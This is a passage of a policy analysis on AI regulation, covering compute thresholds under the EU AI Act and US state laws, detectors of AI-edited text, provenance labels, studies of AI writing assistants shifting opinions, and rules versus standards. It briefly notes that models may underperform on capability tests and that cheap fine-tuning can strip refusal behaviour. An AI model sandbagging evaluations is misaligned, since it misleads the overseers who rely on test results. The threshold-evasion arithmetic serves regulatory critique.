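The guidelines appear to have no rule for adding successive changes together. The criterion refers to "the modification", so the company could argue that it made three modifications, none large enough. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives this argument some support, because it says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances and treats the one-third threshold as the condition for this. However, Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission assesses significance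 case by case. An authority could therefore treat three rounds of training that the company planned together as a single change.

The result also depends on what counts as the "original" model. If each modified version becomes the original for the next change, the limit rises every time. A company that stopped just short of one third in each round could multiply the total computation by almost 4/3 per round, or about 2.4 over three rounds. It would then have added roughly 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the original developer used, without ever reaching the limit. An authority would probably reject this reading if one company made all the changes, but would find it harder to do so if three unrelated companies each modified the previous one's version.

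The original developer can't use this gap. Orrick notes that changes the developer makes to its own model, even after release, count as part of the same model, so its existing duties continue.

A modifier may not know how much computation the original model took to train, since developers often keep the figure secret. The guidelines then use a fixed threshold instead, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. For a model with systemic risk, this is one third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Each of the three changes in the example would also stay below that threshold.

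A more basic objection is that computation measures the effort behind a modification rather than its effect. Fine-tuning can remove much of a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests with a tiny fraction of the original computation, and this could increase risk far more than a long round of training on legal documents. An authority could still act, because the general standard covers any significant change in systemic risk, but the change would look minor under the one-third criterion. The threshold also rises with the computation used to train the original model. If the original took 6 × 10^26 FLOP, a modifier could use almost 2 × 10^26 and stay below the threshold, though that is nearly twice California's threshold for an entire frontier model.

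The two US states have no one-third test. In New York, companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models aren't frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

### What a computation count can miss

Two models with the same capabilities may take very different amounts of computation to train. Pistillo and Villalobos examine legal loopholes this creates and recommend ways to close them.

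Developers can produce a capable model with relatively little compute through distillation, which means training a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher". Suppose a student with 10 billion parameters is trained on 2 trillion tokens generated by a teacher with 500 billion parameters. By the formula above, training the student takes 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Generating text takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so generating the training data takes another 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the AI Act's preamble, generating synthetic data counts towards the total, which is still only about a fifth of 10^25 FLOP. The much larger amount of compute used to train the teacher probably doesn't count.

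As first signed, New York's RAISE Act also covered models distilled from frontier models if the computation cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended definition, as Davis Wright Tremaine gives it, contains only the 10^26 threshold. California's law doesn't explicitly cover distilled models either, according to an article on JD Supra. A developer that distils its own frontier model may still have duties because it trained the original, but a company that distils someone else's model can stay outside both laws.

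A developer can also start from a model that someone else trained and released. Laws that count the original training cover this case in principle, but only if someone knows how much training was done.

Even a complete count of operations gives each one equal weight, although some add far more capability than others. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capability and o3 scored 149, and Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that capabilities began improving faster around when developers started using more reinforcement learning and more computation when models are used. Because these changes came together, it is hard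 to tell how much each contributed.

None of these thresholds includes the computation a model uses when it is run. Legislators could try to convert that computation into an equivalent amount of training computation, but Pistillo and Villalobos warn that the conversion rate may differ between tasks. Extra computation at the time of use may greatly help a model with a mathematical proof, which it can check step by step, but hardly help it recall a date.

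### How quickly does a fixed line go out of date?

A fixed threshold can become too strict or too lenient. As chips get cheaper, more companies can train models above it, including those far from the frontier. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that the investor David Sacks objected in October 2026 to a draft bill with a 10^25 threshold. Sacks said that Anthropic had written the bill and that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

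Better training methods have the opposite effect, because they let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better model designs and training recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient, and performance that took 10^25 FLOP in 2019 would take about 2.3 × 10^23 in 2025. Their largest experiments used only 10^19 FLOP, though, and the improvement may be quite different at a million times that scale.

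Progress may have accelerated since then. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a study for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5, its 2022 model. They measured log-perplexity, or how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, using code from OpenAI's own software. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

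A threshold fails only to the extent that the improvement came from efficiency, so thresholds don't necessarily expire seven times as fast now. If the improvement came from much larger training runs, the new models would exceed the threshold and the law would work as intended. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research and larger training runs at almost the same time. On that account, both causes contributed and the pace may not last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who gives more weight to efficiency.

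The data also come from one company and cover less than a year of the faster trend. Two capability indices show no such break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has suggested that models differ in how well they use long outputs, which could explain the discrepancy. Still, a legislator who fixes a number for five years takes a considerable risk. The Commission can adjust the EU's 10^25 threshold without amending the whole act.

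In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the post in which OpenAI published these data, Pachocki (2026) proposes using the measure as a shared metric for safety standards. Developers would agree on limits and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Such a limit would reflect more efficient pretraining, which a computation count does not. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that the measure doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. Lorica notes that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. GPT-4o and o3 would have looked almost the same under Pachocki's measure.

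### Capability as the trigger

Legislators could avoid these problems by basing duties directly on what a model can do. The EU does this in part, since the Commission can designate a general-purpose model as having systemic risk even if its training took less than 10^25 FLOP. The criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, results on capability tests and the number of business users.

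The designation power depends on the Act's imprecise comparison with "the most advanced models", and Technology's Legal Edge says the Commission has broad leeway in deciding whether a model qualifies. This standard rises automatically as models improve, but it measures a model's rank rather than its danger. The release of better models does not make an older model any less able to help someone attack a power grid.

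Companies set absolute capability thresholds in their safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage severe risks. For example, a company might commit to adding stronger safeguards before it releases a model that can substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires large frontier developers to write, implement and publish such a framework. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the act's definition of catastrophic risk also refers to capabilities, such as expert-level assistance with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks without meaningful human intervention. But each company chooses its own thresholds and tests, so it can set a threshold so high that no model is likely to reach it.

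Evaluators test capability by giving models exam questions or practical tasks, or by comparing how well people perform a task with and without a model's help. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which had a "50% time horizon" of 4 hours and 50 minutes, meaning it was expected to succeed at about half of the tasks of that length.

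A test result is a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that fails to break into a test server might still succeed with better instructions, more attempts or a tool that the evaluators didn't provide. Epoch AI describes a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Scores on this test showed no acceleration, while several other measures did, and Epoch AI suggests that these restrictions may be part of the reason. Models may also underperform on tests.

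A lower bound on a model's capability is good evidence for imposing a duty but poor evidence for lifting one, because evaluators can't try every tool and instruction that a future user might. However, a model that saw the test questions during training can score well without having the skill. Evaluators can reduce that risk by keeping the questions secret.

### Regulating the developer instead

Legislators can also attach duties to the company rather than to each model. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) lists revenue and the number of users among the alternatives to computation as a trigger. Many of the precautions that matter most, such as protecting models from theft and reporting incidents, concern the whole company. A trigger based on the company would also cover its small distilled models, and the company couldn't avoid its duties by dividing one training run into several.

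California and New York use a partial version of this approach. A company that has trained a frontier model faces the heaviest duties only if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers have lighter reporting duties. Because the revenue test applies only to companies that already meet the computation threshold, it can't cover developers that the threshold misses. It only reduces the number of companies with the full set of duties.

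Revenue is also a poor measure of what a developer can build. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, a commentary on federal legislation, cites Safe Superintelligence, which has raised more than $3 billion but may have no revenue. If the law set a minimum revenue for all frontier developers, the company could train a model above 10^26 operations without having to tell anyone. New York's original act would have handled such a company better because it defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on computation to train frontier models. The amendment replaced this with the revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Spending is the better trigger for a law meant to catch danger early, because a company can have high costs long before it has customers.

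Three major federal bills were under discussion in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The bills combine triggers differently.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The draft of the Great American AI Act used the 10^26 threshold but covered only developers with revenue above $50 million (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). The July version of the FRONTIER Act also varied its duties by developer size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the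 bill, and Hashim and colleagues describe the new version as the least prescriptive of the three.

The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so its main duty depends on both the model and its release. This kind of licence does little about models that a company uses only internally, for example to speed up its own AI research. The SAFE AI Act would cover these models by having government evaluators test them before internal or external deployment.

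The SAFE AI Act would also let the regulator require limits on how fast a developer's capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. The government could then limit computation directly, as well as use it to identify models that need attention. The sponsors were still asking for advice on the bill's wording when they published the outline in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Limiting growth would require an agreed way to measure it, and OpenAI's data and the capability indices currently conflict on whether growth has accelerated.

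## Can AI involvement be measured, and does it track harm?

An exemption for minor AI assistance assumes that someone can tell how much the AI did, and that small contributions have small effects. The company that runs a writing tool can at least compare each output with the user's original text. A reader, a social media platform or an authority usually has only the finished text or picture, and must infer what the AI did from traces in the content or from metadata.

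### From yes-or-no detectors to a measure of editing

Most detectors of AI text were built to classify a text as either AI-written or not. In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) tested twelve of them on human writing that a model had only polished. They took 300 texts from before language models were common and had five models polish each one to different degrees, from "extremely minor" changes to changes in 75% of the words. After discarding versions whose meaning had changed too much, they had about 14,700 polished texts.

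Most detectors wrongly flagged 1% to 8% of the untouched texts. Even the lightest polishing raised the rate sharply. GLTR, an older statistical detector, flagged 7% of the untouched texts but 41% of those to which GPT-4o had made extremely minor changes. When Llama-2, a small and dated model, did the same polishing, the commercial detectors ZeroGPT, Pangram and GPTZero flagged 32%, 43% and 65% of the texts. Many detectors also failed to distinguish light polishing from heavy. One flagged 48% of texts with minor changes and 52% of those with major changes. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) describes the same problem in Arabic.

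Whether these flags are errors depends on what the detector is meant to detect. If it is meant to detect any AI use, it would be right to flag every polished text, because AI edited them all. Many of the flags would be wrong under a law that exempts spelling corrections. The flags would also vary by model, because detectors flagged 45% of the texts lightly polished by Llama-2 but only 25% to 32% of those lightly polished by newer models.

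Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025), in *EditLens*, instead trained a detector to estimate how heavily AI had edited a text. They had three models edit human-written texts using 303 instructions, and measured the distance between each original and its edited version. They then trained a language model to predict that distance from the edited version alone. EditLens sorted texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated with 90% accuracy, compared with 75% for the best other detector they tested. Among 1,768 texts edited with the writing assistant Grammarly, those edited with the instruction "Fix any mistakes" scored lowest, and those edited with "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" scored highest. That order fits the EU's lists, which exempt grammar corrections but not summaries.

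EditLens was 94% accurate at separating purely human texts from all others, though three of its four researchers work for Pangram Labs, which sells AI detectors. A detector with that accuracy in a test can still make many wrong accusations in practice. Suppose AI has touched 1,000 of 10,000 texts, and the detector is right about 94% of those and 94% of the purely human ones. It will correctly flag 940 texts and wrongly flag 540, so more than a third of its flags will be wrong.

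The score also depends on a judgment about which edits matter. Thai and colleagues inspected examples and chose a distance of 0.03, on one of their two measures, as the point below which a text still counts as entirely human. This cut-off may be sensible, but a regulator would want to make that choice itself. Their other measure ignores deletions, so if an AI produced a misleading summary just by cutting sentences, the summary would score as almost unedited.

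### Where did the AI edit, and how heavily?

A single score can't distinguish light changes throughout a text from the complete rewriting of one paragraph. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MIXDETECT*, therefore estimate two quantities for each word: whether AI edited it and, if so, how substantially. They combine the results for the whole text as

S = Q × M

where Q is the share of words that AI affected, M is the average intensity of those edits on a scale from 0 to 1, and S is the overall amount of editing. If AI lightly changes 40% of the words, with an intensity of 0.25, S is 0.1. If it completely replaces 10% of the words, S is also 0.1.

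MixDetect scores a random edited word higher than a random unedited one 88.5% of the time. Human revision hardly changes its scores. On 86 student essays, the average score was 0.011 both before and after the students revised their own work, but 0.594 for versions that AI had revised. Its estimates of how substantial each replacement was are much less reliable, with a correlation of only 0.38 with the reference values.

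Bao and colleagues found that MixDetect did slightly better than a small version of EditLens at sorting texts into the three categories, but the largest version had come close to MixDetect's result in EditLens's own tests. They advise against using MixDetect as the sole basis for high-stakes decisions about individuals. Like one of the EditLens measures, it has difficulty with deletions, because a deleted word leaves nothing to score.

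*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) found that AI editing and AI generation change style in different ways, so a regulator could not simply choose a point on one scale. The study used 14 measures of style to compare human and AI-generated texts with 273,420 AI-edited versions of 1,000 human texts. Generated text had a more varied vocabulary than human text and higher entropy, meaning that it spread its word use more evenly. Editing increased variety only slightly and reduced entropy. These measures separated edited from generated text well but were much worse at separating edited from human text, which is the harder distinction for an exemption.

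*Beyond the Final Actor*, by Li, Sheng and colleagues, sorts texts into four categories according to who created them and who edited them. It argues that human writing polished by AI can have different policy consequences from AI writing altered to seem human.

Even a perfect measure of how much AI edited a text would be a poor guide to how much the edits matter. If AI inserts "not" into a 500-word statement about whether tap water is safe, Q is 1/500 and M is 1, so S is 0.002. If it replaces every word with a close synonym, Q is 1 and M is 0.2, so S is 0.2. Only the first edit could make someone ill, although its score is a hundredth of the second.

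### What metadata can record

Software can avoid much of this guesswork by recording edits as they happen. The standard behind Content Credentials comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The standard lets a program attach a signed list of actions, such as opening, cropping or adjusting colours, to a file. An entry in the list can also give a "digital source type" from a vocabulary maintained by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry. The vocabulary has separate terms for a camera image, content created by a trained model, and a composite that includes such content.

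Metadata can accurately record that a photo was edited with AI-generated content without showing how the edit changed the photo's meaning. The entry may be identical whether a photographer used a generative tool to remove a speck of dust or a line of police officers.

In May 2024, Meta began putting a "Made with AI" label on posts, partly based on industry-standard metadata. Photographers complained that the label appeared on real photographs they had only retouched. Meta acknowledged that minor edits with AI tools had led to some of the labels, and in July it changed the wording to "AI info". In September, for content that AI had only edited, it moved the label into a menu. It kept the label in plain view for content it detected as AI-generated.

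The metadata correctly recorded the use of an AI tool, but many viewers would have understood "Made with AI" to mean that the whole picture was artificial. The September change made the label less prominent on all edited photographs, which fixed the problem for retouched ones. However, a news photograph edited to remove the police could then carry a less visible label than an AI-generated image of a sunset.

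Records are also difficult to keep when people and AI take turns. In *Transparency as Architecture*, Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues (2026) analyse automated fact-checking, in which a model uses several sources to assess a claim, and editors repeatedly revise the result. They argue that nobody can cleanly separate the human and AI contributions in this process, and that no common format exists for recording such mixtures across platforms. A single editing program could still log every step, but pasting the text into an email would leave the log behind.

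### How often do labels reach the viewer?

Marks help the public only if platforms read them. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August and September 2026, using keywords related to AI or to risks such as war, floods and elections. Three of the researchers annotated 500 of the posts, using criteria based on the European Commission's July definition of a deep fake.

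The researchers identified 75 deepfakes, 43 of them among the 400 posts found with risk keywords. Only 14 of those 43, or 33%, carried a platform's AI label. With so few cases, sampling error alone means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 47%. Deepfakes in the sample with available view counts had a median of 160,000 views.

The researchers also generated 17 realistic images and videos with ten popular AI tools and uploaded them wherever the platform accepted the format. Platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. Instagram had the highest rate, at 14 of 17, and X the lowest, at 7 of 17. Few of the failures were due to missing machine-readable signals, since 15 of the 17 files carried signals that freely available tools could detect. Most of those signals disappeared when the platforms processed the files.

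These were easy cases, because AI had generated the whole file and nobody had tried to hide it. Photographs with one altered detail would probably be harder. The test also took place before the EU's marking duty applied to older systems, so results may improve as more tools add marks.

Expert judgement is also an imperfect benchmark. On most of the posts, pairs of annotators initially agreed between 79% and 98% of the time, depending on the question, and resolved their disagreements by discussion. The platform had applied AI labels to five posts in which the annotators found no clear sign of AI. Rijsbosch and colleagues say they may have missed the most sophisticated deepfakes, in which case the true labelling rate could be higher or lower than 33%.

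### Do small edits have small effects?

A model asked for a small edit may change more than it was asked to. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared three language models' revisions of 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, with the students' own revisions. One student had written that the perks "do not outweigh the persistent cons". Asked only to fix the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the comparison.

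Across the essays, AI revisions shifted the text further than human revisions did, and mostly in the same direction, even when the models were asked only for minimal or grammatical changes. The researchers measured this with embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that software can compare their content. Embeddings can also reflect style, so a large shift doesn't prove that the argument changed. The models had also received an expert's comments on each essay, some about content, so the task was broader than ordinary spellchecking.

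The same researchers ran a trial in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, 55 of them with access to an AI assistant. Among the 27 who had the AI write much of their essay, the share of neutral essays was 69% higher than in the control group. The other 28 used it lightly or not at all, and their essays resembled the control group's. This is weak evidence for the idea behind an exemption for light assistance, because participants chose how much to use the AI, and the heavy users may have cared less about the question to begin with.

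In a much larger study, *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues assigned the type of assistance at random. They asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political proposals. An AI then wrote a version based on each person's numerical rating of the proposal, their bullet points or their full paragraph, and the person could edit it until it reflected their opinion. More than 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved.

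With AI, writers seemed more extreme in their opinions (by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale), more confident (7.8 points) and more informative (23.4 points). The average shift across 20 such scales depended on what the AI had to work with:

| What the AI received | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| A numerical rating | 10.5 |
| Bullet points | 10.2 |
| A full paragraph to "improve" | 6.0 |
| A full paragraph to "rewrite" | 4.8 |

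More AI involvement therefore meant a larger effect on average, but working from a complete draft only about halved that effect. The task names were a poor guide to the size of the effect, since "improve" sounds milder than "rewrite" but had a slightly larger effect.

Human review did little to limit these shifts. Writers edited the AI's paragraph in only 23% of cases, and their edits were usually slight. In a follow-up with 669 writers, warnings that AI might make their opinions seem more extreme did not reliably change how often they edited the text or preferred the AI's version.

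A changed impression isn't necessarily harmful. Writers welcomed seeming clearer and better informed, and in 63% of cases they preferred the AI's version to their own. They mostly objected to seeming more extreme. In an experiment with 7,996 readers, AI paragraphs moved opinions by 1.4 points more than human ones. The difference was 2.9 points where the AI had distorted perceptions of the writer a lot, and was not significant where it had distorted them little. Röttger and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that AI assistance can be harmless, but the harmless cases were those with a small effect on readers, and counting changed words may not identify them.

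### Small biases and suggestions

Edits too small to matter individually might still matter together. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine language models to improve social media posts on contested topics while preserving their voice and meaning. Software then scored each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The researchers counted only edited posts that stayed on the same side as the original. One model, Gemma 3, still moved posts towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, and the other models showed broadly similar patterns.

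They then modelled what happens when people repeatedly read each other's AI-edited posts. In the simplest version, the AI turns an opinion x into

f(x) = m·x + (1 − m)·ν

where ν is the position towards which the AI pulls, and m is the weight it leaves on the person's own view. Readers average the opinions they see with their own initial opinion, to which they give a weight of λ.

Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, with m = 0.9 and ν = 0.8. One edit moves a post from 0.5 to 0.53. If people give their initial opinion a weight of 0.2, opinions settle at about 0.586, which is nearly three times the shift from one edit. If the weight is 0.8, they settle at about 0.507, a much smaller shift than one edit produces. Amplification therefore depends on how easily people change their minds. This version also assumes that AI edits every post. But a law that applies to each output separately would not cover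 the combined shift, even where it is large.

AI can also influence a text by suggesting what to write next. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues report two experiments in which 2,582 people in total wrote about social issues with an assistant whose autocomplete suggestions favoured one side. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). A survey afterwards showed that participants' own attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the suggestions had a stronger effect than ready-made arguments for the same view, and warnings before or after writing didn't prevent the shift.

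The researchers had deliberately biased the assistant, so the experiments show that suggestions can have these effects, not that ordinary autocomplete does. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. It analyzed 1,291 writing sessions, also with an opinionated assistant, and found that people shifted from recalling their own ideas to evaluating and developing the AI's. Someone who does this may type every word themselves, in which case a detector of AI-written words would find little.

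Most of these studies used small models or models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may be better at preserving a text's meaning when asked. That would make edits safer, but it would not stop a company from building an assistant that favours one side.

### Deferring to AI advice

An AI's contribution to a decision can be as small as one word. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether groups of 12 faces were more sad or more happy overall. They then saw the judgement of an AI that the researchers had trained to be biased, and could change their answer. They did so in 32.7% of the trials in which the AI disagreed with them and in 0.3% of those in which it agreed.

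In another experiment, reported in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, people chose traits for male and female characters, first alone and then with AI recommendations. Recommendations that reinforced gender stereotypes made the choices more stereotyped, and recommendations that challenged stereotypes reversed the pattern. The interaction between the AI's bias, the character's gender and the presence of advice had a large effect (partial η² = 0.60), accounting for 60% of the variation left after setting aside the other effects in the analysis.

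People in the first experiment also kept their own answer in about two-thirds of disagreements, so they didn't always defer to the AI. Deferring can be reasonable if the AI is usually right. Both tasks had low stakes, and a recruiter or judge might take more care. Still, the results support the European Commission's position that a ranking can still matter when a human has the power to override it.

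### Amount and effect as legal tests

Heavier AI editing tends to have a larger effect, but not always. An exemption for light editing would spare most harmless edits, but it would also exempt an inserted "not" that reverses a sentence's meaning, and it would still regulate a faithful paraphrase that changes many words. The EU's test, based on changes to meaning, style or intent, is closer to the harm. Some evidence also supports including style, because AI can make a writer seem more extreme or confident without changing which side they are on.

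Judging meaning automatically is harder than counting changes. To score opinions, Tsirtsis and colleagues needed a separate set of classifiers for each topic, which wouldn't help with a topic nobody had anticipated. Röttger and colleagues found that instructing a model to preserve the writer's position didn't significantly reduce how extreme the writer seemed. They had more success with software trained on readers' ratings to predict how a paragraph would come across. Using it to choose among several drafts cut the distortion by 55%, but it covered only one kind of effect in one kind of writing. The share of writers who preferred the AI's version fell from 59% to 49%, so a company has a commercial reason not to use the software.

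A test of meaning may also need information from both the provider of the writing tool and the platform. The provider can measure the change but often doesn't know the context, and the platform rarely has the original, although it knows the audience.

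## Should the line be a precise rule or a general standard?

A precise rule can limit how many words an AI tool changes, but a limit on changes of meaning usually requires a general standard. Legislators were choosing between rules and standards long before AI, and economists and legal scholars have compared the costs of each.

### When does the law get its content?

A rule attaches a definite legal result to one or more triggering facts, as Korobkin (2000) explains in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*. Under a 65-mile-per-hour speed limit, only the driver's speed matters. A ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard, because no one knows for certain whether the driver broke the law until a court has considered the road, the weather and the traffic.

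Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that the difference between rules and standards is whether the law gets its content before people act or afterwards. He treats the number of factors the law takes into account as a separate question. Either form can be simple or complex, so rules aren't necessarily cruder than standards.

Diver (1983), in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, uses the retirement of airline pilots as an example. US regulators had banned commercial pilots from flying after their 60th birthday. Diver compares that ban with several alternatives, which fit Kaplow's distinction well:

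| | Simple | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Nobody may fly after turning 60 | Tables of disqualifying combinations of age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and so on |
| Standard | Nobody may fly who poses an unreasonable risk | The same, taking into account age, physical condition, alertness, skill and experience |

A detailed rule can include the same factors a court would consider, provided that its drafters think of them in advance. For example, California could exempt cropping only if the crop removes no person from the picture. That would still be a rule, and it would cover the cropped handshake. Critics often complain that rules catch harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct, but they are usually comparing a simple rule with a complex standard.

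Diver judges legal wording by three qualities. It is transparent if its words have a clear and generally accepted meaning, accessible if people can apply it without much effort, and congruent if it produces the results the policymaker wanted. The age limit is transparent and accessible, but it grounds healthy pilots of 61 and lets some unfit pilots of 55 keep flying. The tables may sort pilots more accurately, but they are hard to use.

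These qualities can be measured, at least roughly. Diver suggests giving hypothetical cases to a sample of people who have to follow the law, then recording how often they agree with each other and with the drafters, and how long they take. The European Commission could have tried this with its definition of standard editing. It reversed its view of four edits within two months, so software companies would probably have disagreed about them too.

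### How many cases make a rule worthwhile?

Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, explain the choice between precise and general laws largely as an attempt to minimise costs. Diver builds on their work and considers the rate of compliance, the harm from covering the wrong cases, and the costs of writing and applying the law. Kaplow concentrates on when the costs arise. A rule usually costs more to create, because its drafters must gather information and choose an exact line. A standard usually costs more to apply, because people have to predict what a court will decide it requires, and the court has to decide that if there is a dispute.

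A rule is therefore a better investment when the same question comes up often. If rules and standards are equally accurate, the rule is cheaper when:

number of cases > extra drafting cost ÷ saving per case

Suppose a rule costs €800,000 more to draft than a standard but saves €400 each time someone applies it. The savings cover the extra drafting cost after 2,000 applications.

If the rule is also less accurate, and its mistakes cost society €300 more per case than the standard's, the net saving falls to €100 per case and the rule needs 8,000 cases to break even. If firms then learn to game the rule and the extra cost of mistakes rises to €450, each case costs €50 more under the rule than under the standard, so the rule never breaks even. Over 10,000 cases, the rule would be €200,000 cheaper than the standard if firms didn't game it, but €1.3 million more expensive if they did.

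A "case" in this calculation is any time someone has to apply the law, including when a company decides what it may do. For a writing tool, every output may count. If a list of exempt edits saved the provider a tenth of a cent per output, the savings would cover a cost of €800,000 after 800 million outputs. A tool with 100 million users would reach that number after eight edits per user. The savings would disappear if software could one day judge whether an edit changes meaning as cheaply as it detects that an image has been cropped.

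The saving can also shrink as courts gradually settle the questions that a standard leaves open. Suppose the rule saves €400 in each of the first 1,000 cases but only €100 in each case after that. Ignoring mistakes, the rule now needs 5,000 cases to recover its cost instead of 2,000. Changes in technology can also weaken the case for a rule. If legislators have to redraft it every two years at the same cost, it has to save that amount every two years to break even.

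The cost of mistakes is the hardest to estimate, so a regulator that counts only the costs it can document will choose precise rules over general standards too often.

### The case for rules

With a precise rule, companies can know in advance what the law requires. A small company, for example, can find out before launch whether its photo editor needs to mark a crop, without paying a lawyer to predict how a court would decide. Rules also make it easier to treat companies equally, since two authorities that read the same list of edits should reach the same answer about the same edit, and officials have less opportunity to favour one company over another. Software can also apply a list automatically.

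These advantages grow with the number of cases and officials. Diver reports that, of four US agencies in an earlier study, the mine safety agency had both the most cases and the clearest standard for penalties. Supervising so many decisions individually would have been difficult.

Equal treatment does little good, however, if the rule depends on the wrong fact. Diver imagines a ban on pilots whose surnames end in a vowel, which would be perfectly clear and treat all such pilots alike. Kennedy (1976) discusses a realistic example, the age of legal majority, in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication*. A fixed age is meant to protect people too immature to make contracts, but it also restricts some mature teenagers and leaves some immature adults unprotected.

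Rules also leave officials some discretion, because people on the wrong side of an arbitrary line ask for exceptions and officials have to use their judgement to decide. Diver warns that processing the requests may use up much of the effort the rule was supposed to save.

Kennedy also argues that the choice between rules and standards is political. Using examples mainly from contract law, he links a preference for rules to individualism, the view that people may pursue their own interests within known limits. He links standards to altruism, which requires people to consider others' interests too. In these terms, California's list is individualist because it lets a provider ignore how viewers will interpret a cropped photograph, while the EU's deep-fake test is altruist because it makes a deployer consider viewers' interpretations. Someone who prefers California's list because it is cheaper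 has therefore also taken a position, perhaps without noticing, on what companies owe the public.

### The case for standards

A standard can fit the harm more closely than a precise rule. A test of meaning covers an inserted "not" that makes unsafe water sound safe, and it can exempt a faithful paraphrase that changes every sentence. A standard also makes it harder for companies to plan around the law, because they can't stop just short of a line without knowing exactly where it is. It can also apply to new technology without being amended. California lists eight harmless ways to edit a picture and would have to amend the list if someone invented a ninth, whereas a court in India could apply the existing test of meaning.

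But a standard covers the right cases only if the people who apply it understand it as its drafters did. Diver points out that vague wording can replace the drafters' errors with errors of interpretation. A cautious provider who is unsure what the standard requires may also mark every output, including harmless ones.

A standard's advantage against planning is also limited. A company usually knows more than the authority about its own products and costs, and it can influence the evidence the authority will later see. For example, if a duty applies only as far as it is technically feasible, a company has a reason not to look hard for a feasible method.

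Schlag (1985), in *Rules and Standards*, doubts that arguments of this kind can settle the matter, because each has a familiar counterargument. For example, a vague law could plausibly deter companies from going near the line, or encourage those with good lawyers to argue that almost anything is allowed. This is a fair criticism of general claims that rules or standards are better, but it has less force against a cost comparison for a particular law, which at least identifies the facts that would decide the question. Some of the most important numbers in that comparison are still guesses for the AI laws discussed here.

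### Why editing and generation are a bad place for a line

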